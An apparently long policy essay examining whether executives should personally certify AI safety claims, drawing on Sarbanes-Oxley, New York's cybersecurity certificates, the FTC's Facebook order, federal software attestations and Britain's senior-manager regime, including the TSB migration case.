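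China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A provider must file details of its algorithm and its own assessment of the algorithm's security with the government within ten working days of launching such a service. If the provider used false material to obtain its filing, officials can cancel the filing and issue a warning, and in serious cases fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The rules give officials a person to contact, which may matter more in China than the fine, but they do not require that person to vouch for the assessment.

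### The FRONTIER Act's outside signatures

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not require an officer of the developer to sign anything. Its audit provisions closely resemble SB 1047's, including the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit". The auditor must also assess how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff who implement its framework.

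The omission is most conspicuous in the rules for the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. If Hallam's company were one of them, a licensed independent verifier would send the company and the government a report at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate. The company would have 14 days to describe in writing what it will do about any problems. Within another seven days, the verifier's lead partner would sign an opinion on whether those plans are good enough. By day 30, the company would have to send the government a response that includes the lead partner's name, business address, email address and telephone number, but the response wouldn't have to name Hallam.

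The bill requires large developers to register three contacts. The first is responsible for receiving enquiries and could be a junior lawyer. The company faces a penalty of $10,000 a day for false information in the registration, but the contact does not vouch for anything about safety.

An outside signatory has some advantages over Hallam. The verifier's partner has no product to launch, while Hallam might be under pressure to explain away a finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that makes such a finding must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the company to suspend the model.

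Under the FRONTIER Act, the people inside the company who know most about the danger don't sign anything, and the outside verifiers who do sign are mostly protected from lawsuits. Licensed verifiers are immune from suits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that negligently approves poor safeguards could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages. ARI proposes what seems a better rule, which would limit this kind of protection to the period when the government is running its own examinations alongside the verifiers, and phase it out as the government came to depend on them.

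The bill sets a prison sentence of up to ten years and a fine of up to $1 million for anyone who wilfully violates one of the Secretary's emergency orders or directs someone else to violate it. An executive who told staff to keep training a model suspended by such an order could go to prison. The bill sets no prison sentence for an executive who lies to prevent the Secretary from issuing an order, but a general federal statute already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency, whether or not the statement is signed.

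The FRONTIER Act would probably also stop states from filling the gap. It bars them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risks or what their tests found. An officer's statement like the one in SB 1047 consists largely of such disclosures. California could argue that the signature is only a formality added to information the company already provides, but then the requirement would hardly be worth defending in court.

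### Proposals from developers and advocates

Anthropic (2026) comes closer to executive certification in the policy framework it published in June. Each developer would name in its safety framework the corporate officer "primarily accountable" for carrying it out. The developer would also certify to a government agency every year that it had complied with its safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. But the proposal doesn't require the accountable officer, or any other officer, to sign that certification. Congress could add this requirement in a few words.

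The proposal is stronger on checking. An independent evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, question its staff, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with any of the key claims. Hallam would have to consider that the evaluator might publicly contradict her within months.

An earlier version, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, also had a responsible officer and a company certificate, but the company would have had to confirm before each deployment that it had implemented its framework. The June proposal relies on a yearly certificate, supplemented by published documentation when a significantly more capable model comes out. Confirmation before deployment is more useful for deciding whether to launch. However, the earlier version gave companies 30 days to cure a violation. This makes sense for a late report, but it is hard to see how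 a company would cure a deliberate false statement.

ARI's blueprint penalises knowingly false statements, protects companies that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and never treats a truthful disclosure alone as grounds for a penalty. Those rules would also be sensible for an executive who had to certify a company's reports. ARI models its reports on the automation of AI research on two forms that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the quarterly 10-Q and the 8-K for sudden developments. It adopts the filing schedule and the four-day deadline for material changes but doesn't propose a signatory, although chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify every 10-Q.

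OpenAI's blueprint offers the least here. Companies would face "enforceable consequences" for not meeting their obligations, and the law would preserve liability for severe harms without blanket exemptions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, calls this the blueprint's least developed provision. OpenAI doesn't specify what standard of care a developer must meet, who could sue, or whether compliance would count as a defence. Khan writes that "Detection without a defined consequence does not bind." Government evaluators could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. Hallam's signature would matter more under this scheme than under most of the others, because there would be so few other checks to keep a bad model from reaching users.

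Amodei's November essay on pacing AI development proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. None of these depends on an executive's word. If they all worked, a certificate would add relatively little. But evaluators and officials would still rely on companies to tell them what models exist and what they are doing, and an officer could reasonably certify that this information was complete.

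### Signatures on the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a safety document that Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was not among them.

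The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The arrangement resembles the one public companies use for their accounts, but it does not include an executive who later certifies that the controls exist and work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would form a committee to oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they rarely have access to each other's test results, and they might all prefer to avoid conflict. A chief executive who breaks the promise currently risks embarrassment and perhaps the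 president's displeasure. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Congress could add the missing certificate if it does so.

The promise could also gain legal force if a company that sells shares tells investors it has the controls described in the accord, because it has then made a statement of fact.

### Safety claims in Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company's chief executive, its finance and accounting chiefs, and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement for such a sale. If the statement contains a materially false claim when it takes effect, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue the company and everyone who signed.

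The company is strictly liable, apart from a few narrow defences. The individuals have a further defence if they can prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the statement was true. Hallam's certificate lacked this "after reasonable inquiry" standard. Anyone who wilfully makes a false statement in the document can also go to prison for up to five years.

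Anthropic's officers are signing some statements about AI safety. In an amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, the company said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed. Federal law normally protects companies' forecasts from some lawsuits, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings. If this claim or a description of Anthropic's safeguards proved materially false, and investors lost money as a result, the chief executive might have to explain to a court what he had done to check it.

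Courts also have a rule for hedged claims, which are common in Anthropic's risk report. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it. If a registration statement described a model as "unlikely" to have some dangerous ability when the company had hardly tested for it, an investor could argue that any reasonable reader would have assumed proper testing. The same rule could apply to safety certificates.

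But this liability is poorly suited to protecting the public. It compensates shareholders for a fall in the share price, up to the offering price, and gives nothing to people the model injures. A false claim creates liability only if it would be important to a reasonable investor, who may care more about a delayed product than about a small chance of mass death. A company can also satisfy the law by disclosing the danger. If Anthropic disclosed that its next model might help someone start a pandemic, and that it intended to sell the model anyway, its officers could sign without violating securities law.

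The signatures also cover only the registration statement, which ordinarily does not include risk reports or model safety documentation on the company's website. Other securities rules still penalize companies that knowingly or recklessly deceive investors in those documents. Once the offering is complete, Anthropic's chief executive and chief financial officer will have to certify its quarterly and annual reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

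## Certifying a document: chief executives and company accounts

Anthropic's officers will have to sign certificates of a kind introduced in the summer of 2002. Enron, an energy trader that had kept large debts off its books, had gone bankrupt the previous December. In February its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told Congress that he was not an accountant. In June the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded nearly $4 billion of running costs as investments, which made a loss look like a profit. Both companies had published audited accounts.

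The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), which followed ten hearings, explains why the committee wanted executives to sign their companies' reports. Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the SEC, had told the committee of "growing doubt about whether audited financial statements are believable". President Bush had already proposed that chief executives personally vouch for their companies' reports every quarter. One witness, who spoke for large investors, wanted the outside auditors and the board's audit committee to sign too, but the Banking Committee chose to require signatures only from the chief executive and the chief financial officer.

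In late June, before Congress acted, the SEC ordered the same two officers at large companies to swear that their latest reports were materially truthful and complete, or to explain why they couldn't. The SEC (2002) listed 947 companies that had to comply. According to Computerworld's *Network vendor chiefs sign SEC statements*, WorldCom and Qwest, another telephone company, filed explanations instead of oaths, both citing SEC investigations. Investors can learn a good deal from an officer's refusal to sign, even if nobody goes to prison.

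### What the two officers sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 with two separate certificates in it. Section 302, which the U.S. Code (2010) reproduces, covers every quarterly and annual report. Each officer certifies six things:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact (one that would matter to a reasonable investor) and omits nothing that would make it misleading.
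3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects.
4. The officers are responsible for the company's internal controls. They have designed the controls so that important information reaches them, evaluated the controls within the previous 90 days, and put their conclusions in the report.
5. They have told the auditors and the audit committee about all significant weaknesses in the controls. They have also disclosed any fraud, however small, by managers or by other staff with a significant role in the controls.
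6. They have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

In section 302, the phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" applies only to the truth of the report and the fairness of the accounts. An officer may honestly not know that a subsidiary has invented a sale, but she is much less likely to be honestly mistaken about whether she evaluated the controls last month. Hallam's "to my knowledge" certificate gave her a reason not to ask questions. Section 302 largely fixes this by making the officer certify that a system exists to report such information to her.

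The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) made the certificate stricter in two ways. First, "fairly presents" is a broader standard than compliance with accounting rules, so officers can't defend misleading accounts by showing that they followed those rules. Second, the SEC extended the statement about controls to non-financial information. A listed AI company would therefore need controls that bring a dangerous test result to the chief executive's attention if the company might have to disclose it to investors.

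Nobody may change the wording of the certificate, even if the change seems trivial. This stops each company's lawyers from negotiating a softer version. The SEC described the work of certifying as "reading and thinking critically" about each report. It estimated that certifying would add five hours of work to a foreign company's annual report, which seems low for a bank with operations in forty countries.

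Section 302 sets no penalty of its own. The SEC can bring a civil case against an officer who signs a false certificate, and investors can sue under general securities fraud law if they can show the officer acted at least recklessly. Officers faced liability for false reports before 2002, so the certificate mostly made it harder for them to claim that the accounts were someone else's job.

Section 906, which appears in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2024), sets the criminal penalties. It requires the same two officers to state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The statement doesn't mention their knowledge, but they commit a crime only if they know that the report falls short. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the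 officer certifies "willfully". Both offences require knowledge, but courts usually take "willfully" to mean that the defendant also knew that the conduct was unlawful.

Joe Biden, then a senator and one of section 906's two sponsors, explained the section's limits in the Congressional Record (2002). An earlier version covered recklessness, but the final version would not punish officers who acted from "ignorance, mistake, accident or even sloppiness". Biden called it a "relatively meek certification". He also regretted that Congress had dropped the chairman of the board from the list of signatories, because a crooked chief executive might avoid signing by changing titles.

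### How one sale reaches the chief executive

Neither officer can check every sale, so most large companies use sub-certification. Take an invented maker of industrial pumps with $4 billion in yearly revenue. On 30 December its Ohio unit ships $6 million of pumps to a distributor and records a sale. The unit's sales manager has promised the distributor by email that it can return whatever it doesn't sell. Some of the $6 million therefore probably shouldn't count as revenue yet, but the controller who keeps the unit's books has never seen the email. In January the figure goes up through the company:

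1. The sales manager signs a questionnaire that asks about side agreements with customers.
2. The unit's controller signs a statement that, to her knowledge, the unit's accounts are complete and follow company policy.
3. The head of the division and its finance director sign a similar statement for eleven units, including Ohio.
4. The group controller combines the divisions' accounts. A committee of lawyers and accountants then reviews the draft report and any problems that people have noted on their forms.
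5. The finance chief and the chief executive read the report, question the committee, and sign.

By the last step, the $6 million is part of a single revenue figure, and the chief executive has no practical way to identify it.

The law doesn't require these steps. The SEC declined to prescribe a procedure and only recommended a committee like the one in step four.

The questionnaire is the most valuable part. Without it, the company might never have asked the sales manager about side agreements. If he mentions the email, the controller can quickly correct the accounts, and if he lies, the company has a signed record of his false answer. If a manager partway up the chain refuses to sign, the people above have to find out why.

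But suppose the sales manager thinks the email is ordinary customer service, not a side agreement. He signs in good faith, and so does everyone above him, but the accounts are wrong. The sales manager can say accounting isn't his job, the controller can say she never saw the email, and the chief executive can say he relied on a careful process with five levels of review. Adding a sixth level would probably make things worse, because it would give one more person a reason to trust the papers from below.

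Under section 302, the two officers are still responsible for the design of this process. If the questionnaire had no question about returns, that omission would be a weakness in the controls they certified having evaluated, but it wouldn't by itself prove that they knew about the weakness. FindLaw's guide to the certificate advises officers to read and understand the whole filing before signing. This is sound advice, but following it wouldn't uncover the email.

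Hallam would face the same difficulty if a tester privately thought an evaluation was too easy but had to report on the form only whether the model had passed. She would also lack some of the help that the pump company's officers get. Accountants have detailed rules on when a shipment counts as a sale, and an outside auditor tests a sample of the entries every year.

Small amounts are easy to hide in either setting. Staff at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals in Alabama, kept many false entries below $5,000 because they knew the auditors looked at larger ones. Together, these entries helped produce one of the biggest accounting frauds of the period.

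### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

HealthSouth's fraud inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2002. Richard Scrushy, its founder and chief executive, was the first chief executive criminally charged with falsely certifying company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Before the trial, his lawyers argued that section 906 of the Act was unconstitutionally vague, but the judge disagreed.

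All five people who had served as HealthSouth's finance chief pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud and testified against Scrushy. His lawyers argued that the five had run the fraud behind his back and were blaming him in return for lighter sentences. On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted him of all 36 remaining charges. Some jurors said afterwards that they had seen too little direct evidence.

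The certificate may have had more effect on one of his subordinates, Weston Smith, who was finance chief in the summer of 2002. Smith testified that he at first refused to certify the accounts that August. He signed after his superiors persuaded him, but went to prosecutors the following March and pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. He received 27 months in prison. Smith was hoping for leniency when he gave this account, but if it is true, the new certification requirement helped to end a fraud that had lasted for years.

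Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom resigned in April 2002, before the SEC's order, and never signed a certificate of this kind. He too argued that his finance chief had deceived him, but a New York jury convicted him of fraud in March 2005, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. The judge had told jurors that they could treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. This rule achieves much of what people hope a certificate will achieve, whether or not the defendant has signed anything.

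In 2007 Scrushy settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million. In 2009 an Alabama judge ruling in a suit brought on HealthSouth's behalf found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. A civil case requires less proof than a criminal one, and the Alabama judgment didn't depend on section 906.

### Other cases, and pay that officers must return

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since then, and convictions based on the certificate alone are hard to find. They have little need for it because Sarbanes-Oxley also created a securities fraud offence with a maximum sentence of 25 years, longer than the maximum for a false certificate. A conviction under section 906 requires proof that the officer knew the accounts were false, and prosecutors who can prove that can usually prove fraud as well.

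In civil cases, the SEC often adds a false certificate to other charges. An exception came in 2014, when it accused two officers of QSGI, a small computer equipment company in Florida, of lying in the part of the certificate about controls. According to the SEC, the chief executive had certified that he took part in evaluating the controls when he hadn't, and both officers had hidden problems with the inventory records from the auditors. The finance chief settled for a $23,000 penalty and a five-year ban from serving as a public company officer. This is the best example of a certificate being useful where fraud law is harder to apply, because the SEC could check whether an evaluation had taken place. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency can sue an officer specifically for certifying a false report.

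Investors have had less success using the certificate as evidence of fraud. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), another appeals court held that signing a false certificate suggests fraud only if the officer had reason to suspect a problem, for example because of glaring irregularities. Otherwise, the court reasoned, whenever a company got its accounts wrong, its two top officers would be presumed to have committed fraud. The rule is fair to honest officers, but investors still have to find most of the evidence they would have needed without the certificate.

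Section 304 of the Act has probably cost officers more money. If misconduct forces a company to correct its published accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses, share-based pay and profits from selling the company's shares that they received in the 12 months after the accounts were first published. William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, agreed in 2007 to give up $468 million in a case about backdated share options, most of it under this section.

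An officer may have to repay money without having done anything wrong. In 2009 the SEC demanded that Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, return some of his pay, without accusing him of any part in the company's fraud. He returned $2.8 million in 2011. *Jensen* later confirmed that misconduct by the company is enough. The duty to repay comes with the officer's post rather than with the signature, and British banking rules take this approach much further. American stock exchange rules from 2023 also require listed companies to recover overpaid bonuses from executives after correcting their accounts, even if nobody misbehaved.

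An AI law could copy this fairly easily. If Hallam's company had to withdraw a safety case because of her staff's misconduct, she could lose her launch bonus without a prosecutor having to prove what she knew. But a company initially decides for itself whether to correct its accounts, and an executive with a bonus at stake has a reason to call an error too small to correct. A developer would have the same reason not to withdraw a safety case.

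The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of how many officers the certificate deterred, which researchers have tried to estimate from companies' reporting and share prices. The low number does show that executives have not regularly gone to prison for signing false certificates under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### New York's option to admit non-compliance

The New York State Department of Financial Services has required banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to certify their cybersecurity every year since 2018. The original form, the *Certification of Compliance*, closely resembled the top of the pump company's process. A board or senior officer stated that they had reviewed reports and certifications from staff, vendors and others as necessary, and certified that the firm's programme complied "to the best of" their knowledge. According to JD Supra, the firm did not submit supporting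 papers but had to keep them for five years in case the department asked for them.

The rule had a serious flaw. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that a firm couldn't certify compliance if it had discovered any breach during the year, even a minor one that it fixed at once. A large bank will nearly always have some breach. An honest officer therefore couldn't file the certification, and not filing was also a breach, while a less careful officer at another bank could sign the form and face no consequences. Anthropic would have had the same problem under such a rule, because some of its evaluations were three days late.

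NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) replaced this with a choice. By 15 April each year, a firm must either certify that it "materially complied" during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. A firm that acknowledges non-compliance must identify each section of the rule it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of the failures, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that it has fixed them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign, whichever option the firm chooses. A certificate must also be based on enough data and documents to demonstrate compliance, as the insurance agents' association Big I New York notes in its summary.

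This design suits a field as untidy as AI safety better than Sarbanes-Oxley's does, because it gives an officer a legal way to report bad news and has the person who understands the system sign alongside the person who controls the budget. Its weak point is the word "materially". An acknowledgment gives the regulator a signed list of the firm's violations, so officers have a strong incentive to decide that a gap wasn't material.

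NYDFS has generally punished the firm for a false certificate, rather than the executive who signed it. In 2021 the broker National Securities paid $3 million in a case that included a false certificate. Its officers had not fully introduced a required login protection.

The rule remains in force, and its last phased requirements took effect in November 2025, according to ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance Resource Center*. The certificates due in April 2027 will be the first to cover a full calendar year with every requirement in place. New York is still enforcing the rule. *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses* (Appel, 2026) reports that two mortgage companies reached settlements totaling $6.75 million in November 2026. Rocket paid $2 million, and Nationstar, which trades as Mr. Cooper, paid the rest.

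Rocket's weaknesses included poor login protection and, until December 2020, no written procedure for disposing of customers' data. With these gaps, it could not properly have certified compliance under the rule at the time. But Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m* does not list the provision on certificates among the breaches. The department evidently thought it was enough to punish the weaknesses themselves.

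### Mark Zuckerberg's privacy certificates

New York's rule covers thousands of firms, whereas the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) designed a certificate for Facebook alone when it settled a case against the company for $5 billion in July 2019. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information.

Under the new order, Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that Facebook's privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. Designated compliance officers must submit their own certificates. The FTC said a false certificate would expose whoever submitted it to civil and criminal penalties.

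The order also requires an independent assessor to review the programme every two years and a board committee of independent directors to oversee it, as a check on the signatures. Zuckerberg controls most of the company's votes, but he can't remove the compliance officers by himself because only that committee can approve their removal. If he could dismiss anyone who refused to sign, their certificates would be worth little.

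The order requires Zuckerberg to certify that Facebook has a privacy programme, but not that users' data is safe. Hallam's "we followed our procedure" certificate had the same limitation, but the government negotiated Facebook's procedure and the company can't rewrite it. Two of the five commissioners still voted against the settlement, objecting that it left Facebook's business model alone and released the company and its executives from liability for past conduct. Under the settlement, Zuckerberg accepted personal responsibility for future statements and avoided a personal penalty for earlier events.

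A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, and the order lasts for 20 years. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had failed to comply fully, and proposed stricter terms, including a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta disputed the allegations and went to court to stop the proceeding. The FTC relied partly on gaps that the independent assessor had found and did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certificate, so the assessor had been more useful than his certification, at least for discovering problems.

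### Software sold to the US government

The US government's version began after Russian hackers put malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter several federal agencies, which investigators discovered in 2020. A top executive's signature would not obviously have caught this. President Biden ordered agencies to improve the security of the software they bought, and in 2022 the White House told them to collect a signed form from its producers.

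Under the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, the chief executive or a designated employee attests that the company develops the software in secure environments, makes a good-faith effort to keep its supply of code trustworthy, records where the code comes from, and checks for vulnerabilities. A wilfully false statement may be a federal crime.

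Who could sign the form was disputed. A draft in late 2023 would have allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, Federal News Network reported. The final version let the chief executive delegate to any employee with authority to bind the company. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* describes this as one of several substantive changes. The final form also qualified the whole statement with "to the best of my knowledge" and didn't require the signatory to review anything before signing. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering the data.

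Other parts of the form were better. The attestation covered future versions of the software until the company told agencies that its practices had changed. An AI developer that updates a model every few weeks would need something similar, although a change in the model's abilities can undermine a safety case even if the company's practices stay the same. A company that couldn't attest to every practice could list the gaps, explain how it was limiting the risk, and submit a plan to fix them. It could also replace the signature with an assessment by an approved outside body, which a careful buyer would probably prefer.

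The requirement lasted less than two years after the final form came out. Vought (2026) cancelled it for the White House budget office on 23 January 2026, in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, but each now sets its own policy. The administration had earlier withdrawn a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

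It was fair to call the form "unproven", since the government hadn't shown that it made software safer. "Burdensome" is harder to believe, because the form took an afternoon to complete, though building the practices behind it could take a small company far more work. Lipner wrote *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* for SAFECode, an industry group whose members would have had to sign. He thought any company with a mature security programme would already have most of the evidence, so he didn't find the attestation especially burdensome. His main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own security framework.

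## Answering for part of a business: senior managers in British banks

British law makes each senior manager of a bank answer for a named part of the business all year round, whether or not she signs anything. An officer who signs American accounts or a software form, by contrast, vouches for one statement on one date. Parliament chose the British approach after the 2008 financial crisis, when the government spent tens of billions of pounds rescuing banks and regulators took action against almost none of the people who had run them.

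The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both houses, reported in June 2013 that senior figures had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*. The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, which regulates how firms treat their customers, replied that when things went wrong, individuals "claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decision-making". In December 2013, a speaker told the House of Lords that regulators had fined one senior banker over the financial crisis and taken no action against any chief executive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013). That banker was Peter Cummings, head of corporate lending at HBOS, who paid £500,000.

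Regulators already vetted people before they took senior posts, but not always well. They had approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank, which turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital. The bigger problem was that, after people were appointed, the rules didn't make banks record clearly who was responsible for what. If nine people on a committee approve a disastrous loan, each can truthfully say that the other eight agreed. The Bank of England's *BoE response to Final Report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* adopts the Commission's statement that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned" as the principle of the new rules.

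### How the regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began for banks in March 2016. It applied fully to insurers from the end of 2018 and to most other financial firms from a year later. The FCA runs it jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the regime's main parts.

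Before appointing a chief executive, a finance chief, a head of operations or the chair of an important board committee, a bank must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper. One or both regulators must then approve her. She also needs a statement of responsibilities, which lists what she will answer for. Some duties come with the post. The head of operations, for example, is always responsible for the bank's technology. Other duties, such as outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers, can go to various people, but the bank must assign each one to somebody. The bank then combines the statements and its reporting lines in a responsibilities map, which a regulator can check for gaps.

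Once in post, a senior manager must take reasonable steps to keep her area under effective control and within the rules. She may delegate, but must choose suitable people and oversee them. She must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told.

The "certification" in the regime's name applies to the staff below her. Each year the bank itself checks that traders, advisers and others who could do significant harm are fit and proper for their jobs, and issues them certificates. A trader's certificate means that his employer thinks he is competent and honest, but it does not cover whether his trades are safe.

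A responsibilities map would be useful at an AI company even if nobody signed a safety case. Under the British rules, OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator who was in charge of its Preparedness work, and Google would have had to name the people behind its "governance function".

### The burden of proof

Parliament originally passed a stricter version of the regime in a 2013 Act. If a bank broke a rule, the senior manager in charge of that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop this reversed burden of proof.

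Its stated reason was that it now planned to extend the regime to the whole financial sector, and that the reversed burden would be disproportionate for tens of thousands of smaller firms. Banks had also lobbied against the reversed burden, and some lawyers thought it conflicted with the right to a fair trial. Opponents called the change a concession to the banks. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime.

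A regulator now has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken. The statement of responsibilities largely settles the second point. Bailey was probably right about well-run banks, where the minutes show what a manager asked and what she heard in reply. The change matters more where records are poor, because missing minutes now weaken the regulator's case, when under the original rule they would have weakened the manager's defence. American securities law still makes the individuals who sign a share offering prove they took reasonable care, so reversing the burden of proof is less unusual than the banks suggested.

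The same 2013 Act made it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. The maximum sentence is seven years. The offence applies only if the bank fails, so it does not cover most cases, including the best-known one about an assurance.

### Carlos Abarca's word for it

TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and began moving it to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had until recently been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. His responsibilities at TSB included managing the migration and overseeing SABIS.

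The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what went wrong. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no contracts. In October 2017 a risk report warned TSB's board that the bank still couldn't understand its exposure to them. The few services that TSB had moved early, including its mobile app and cash machines, kept having problems. The project missed its first date, in November 2017, and then fell behind the revised plan too. The decisive assurances all came in April 2018:

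1. On 4 April SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready.
2. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca. Three of the four had confirmed and it expected no trouble with the fourth. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern.
3. On 10 April the fourth confirmation arrived. The board met that day to consider giving Lloyds notice, which would end TSB's right to a fallback system.
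4. On 17 April SABIS finished the remaining tests, and Abarca gave the board a written attestation.
5. On 18 April the board considered a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead. TSB migrated that weekend.

The heads of all the business functions gave identically worded attestations, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. He wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it "will have performed" its obligations in time. He added that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter from SABIS, so the directors were relying on Abarca's account of SABIS's assurance, which itself relied on assurances from the suppliers.

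The data moved across successfully, but many customers couldn't use their accounts, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. It paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* (2023). The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, including £29.75 million from the FCA, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

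The PRA criticised Abarca for treating expectations as facts. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. He knew work was outstanding when he received SABIS's letter, but he didn't ask for an updated one in the 13 days before the board's decision. He never checked whether SABIS had critically examined what its suppliers told it. He also didn't make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the trouble with the early services. The PRA thought this fell outside the range of reasonable conduct for someone in his job.

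The PRA made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless. Sincerity would have protected him from prosecution under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the PRA could fine him anyway because his duty was to take reasonable steps. It also didn't have to prove his attestation false. The attestation mattered as evidence because it showed how little he was relying on. Hallam is most likely to fail in this way. If a contractor wrote that it expected to finish attacking her model next week and foresaw no problems, she would need to find out whether it had finished and what it had found before telling her board that the model was ready.

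The penalty was modest, at between five and six weeks' pay. The PRA started with 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. Regulators concluded the case five years after the failure.

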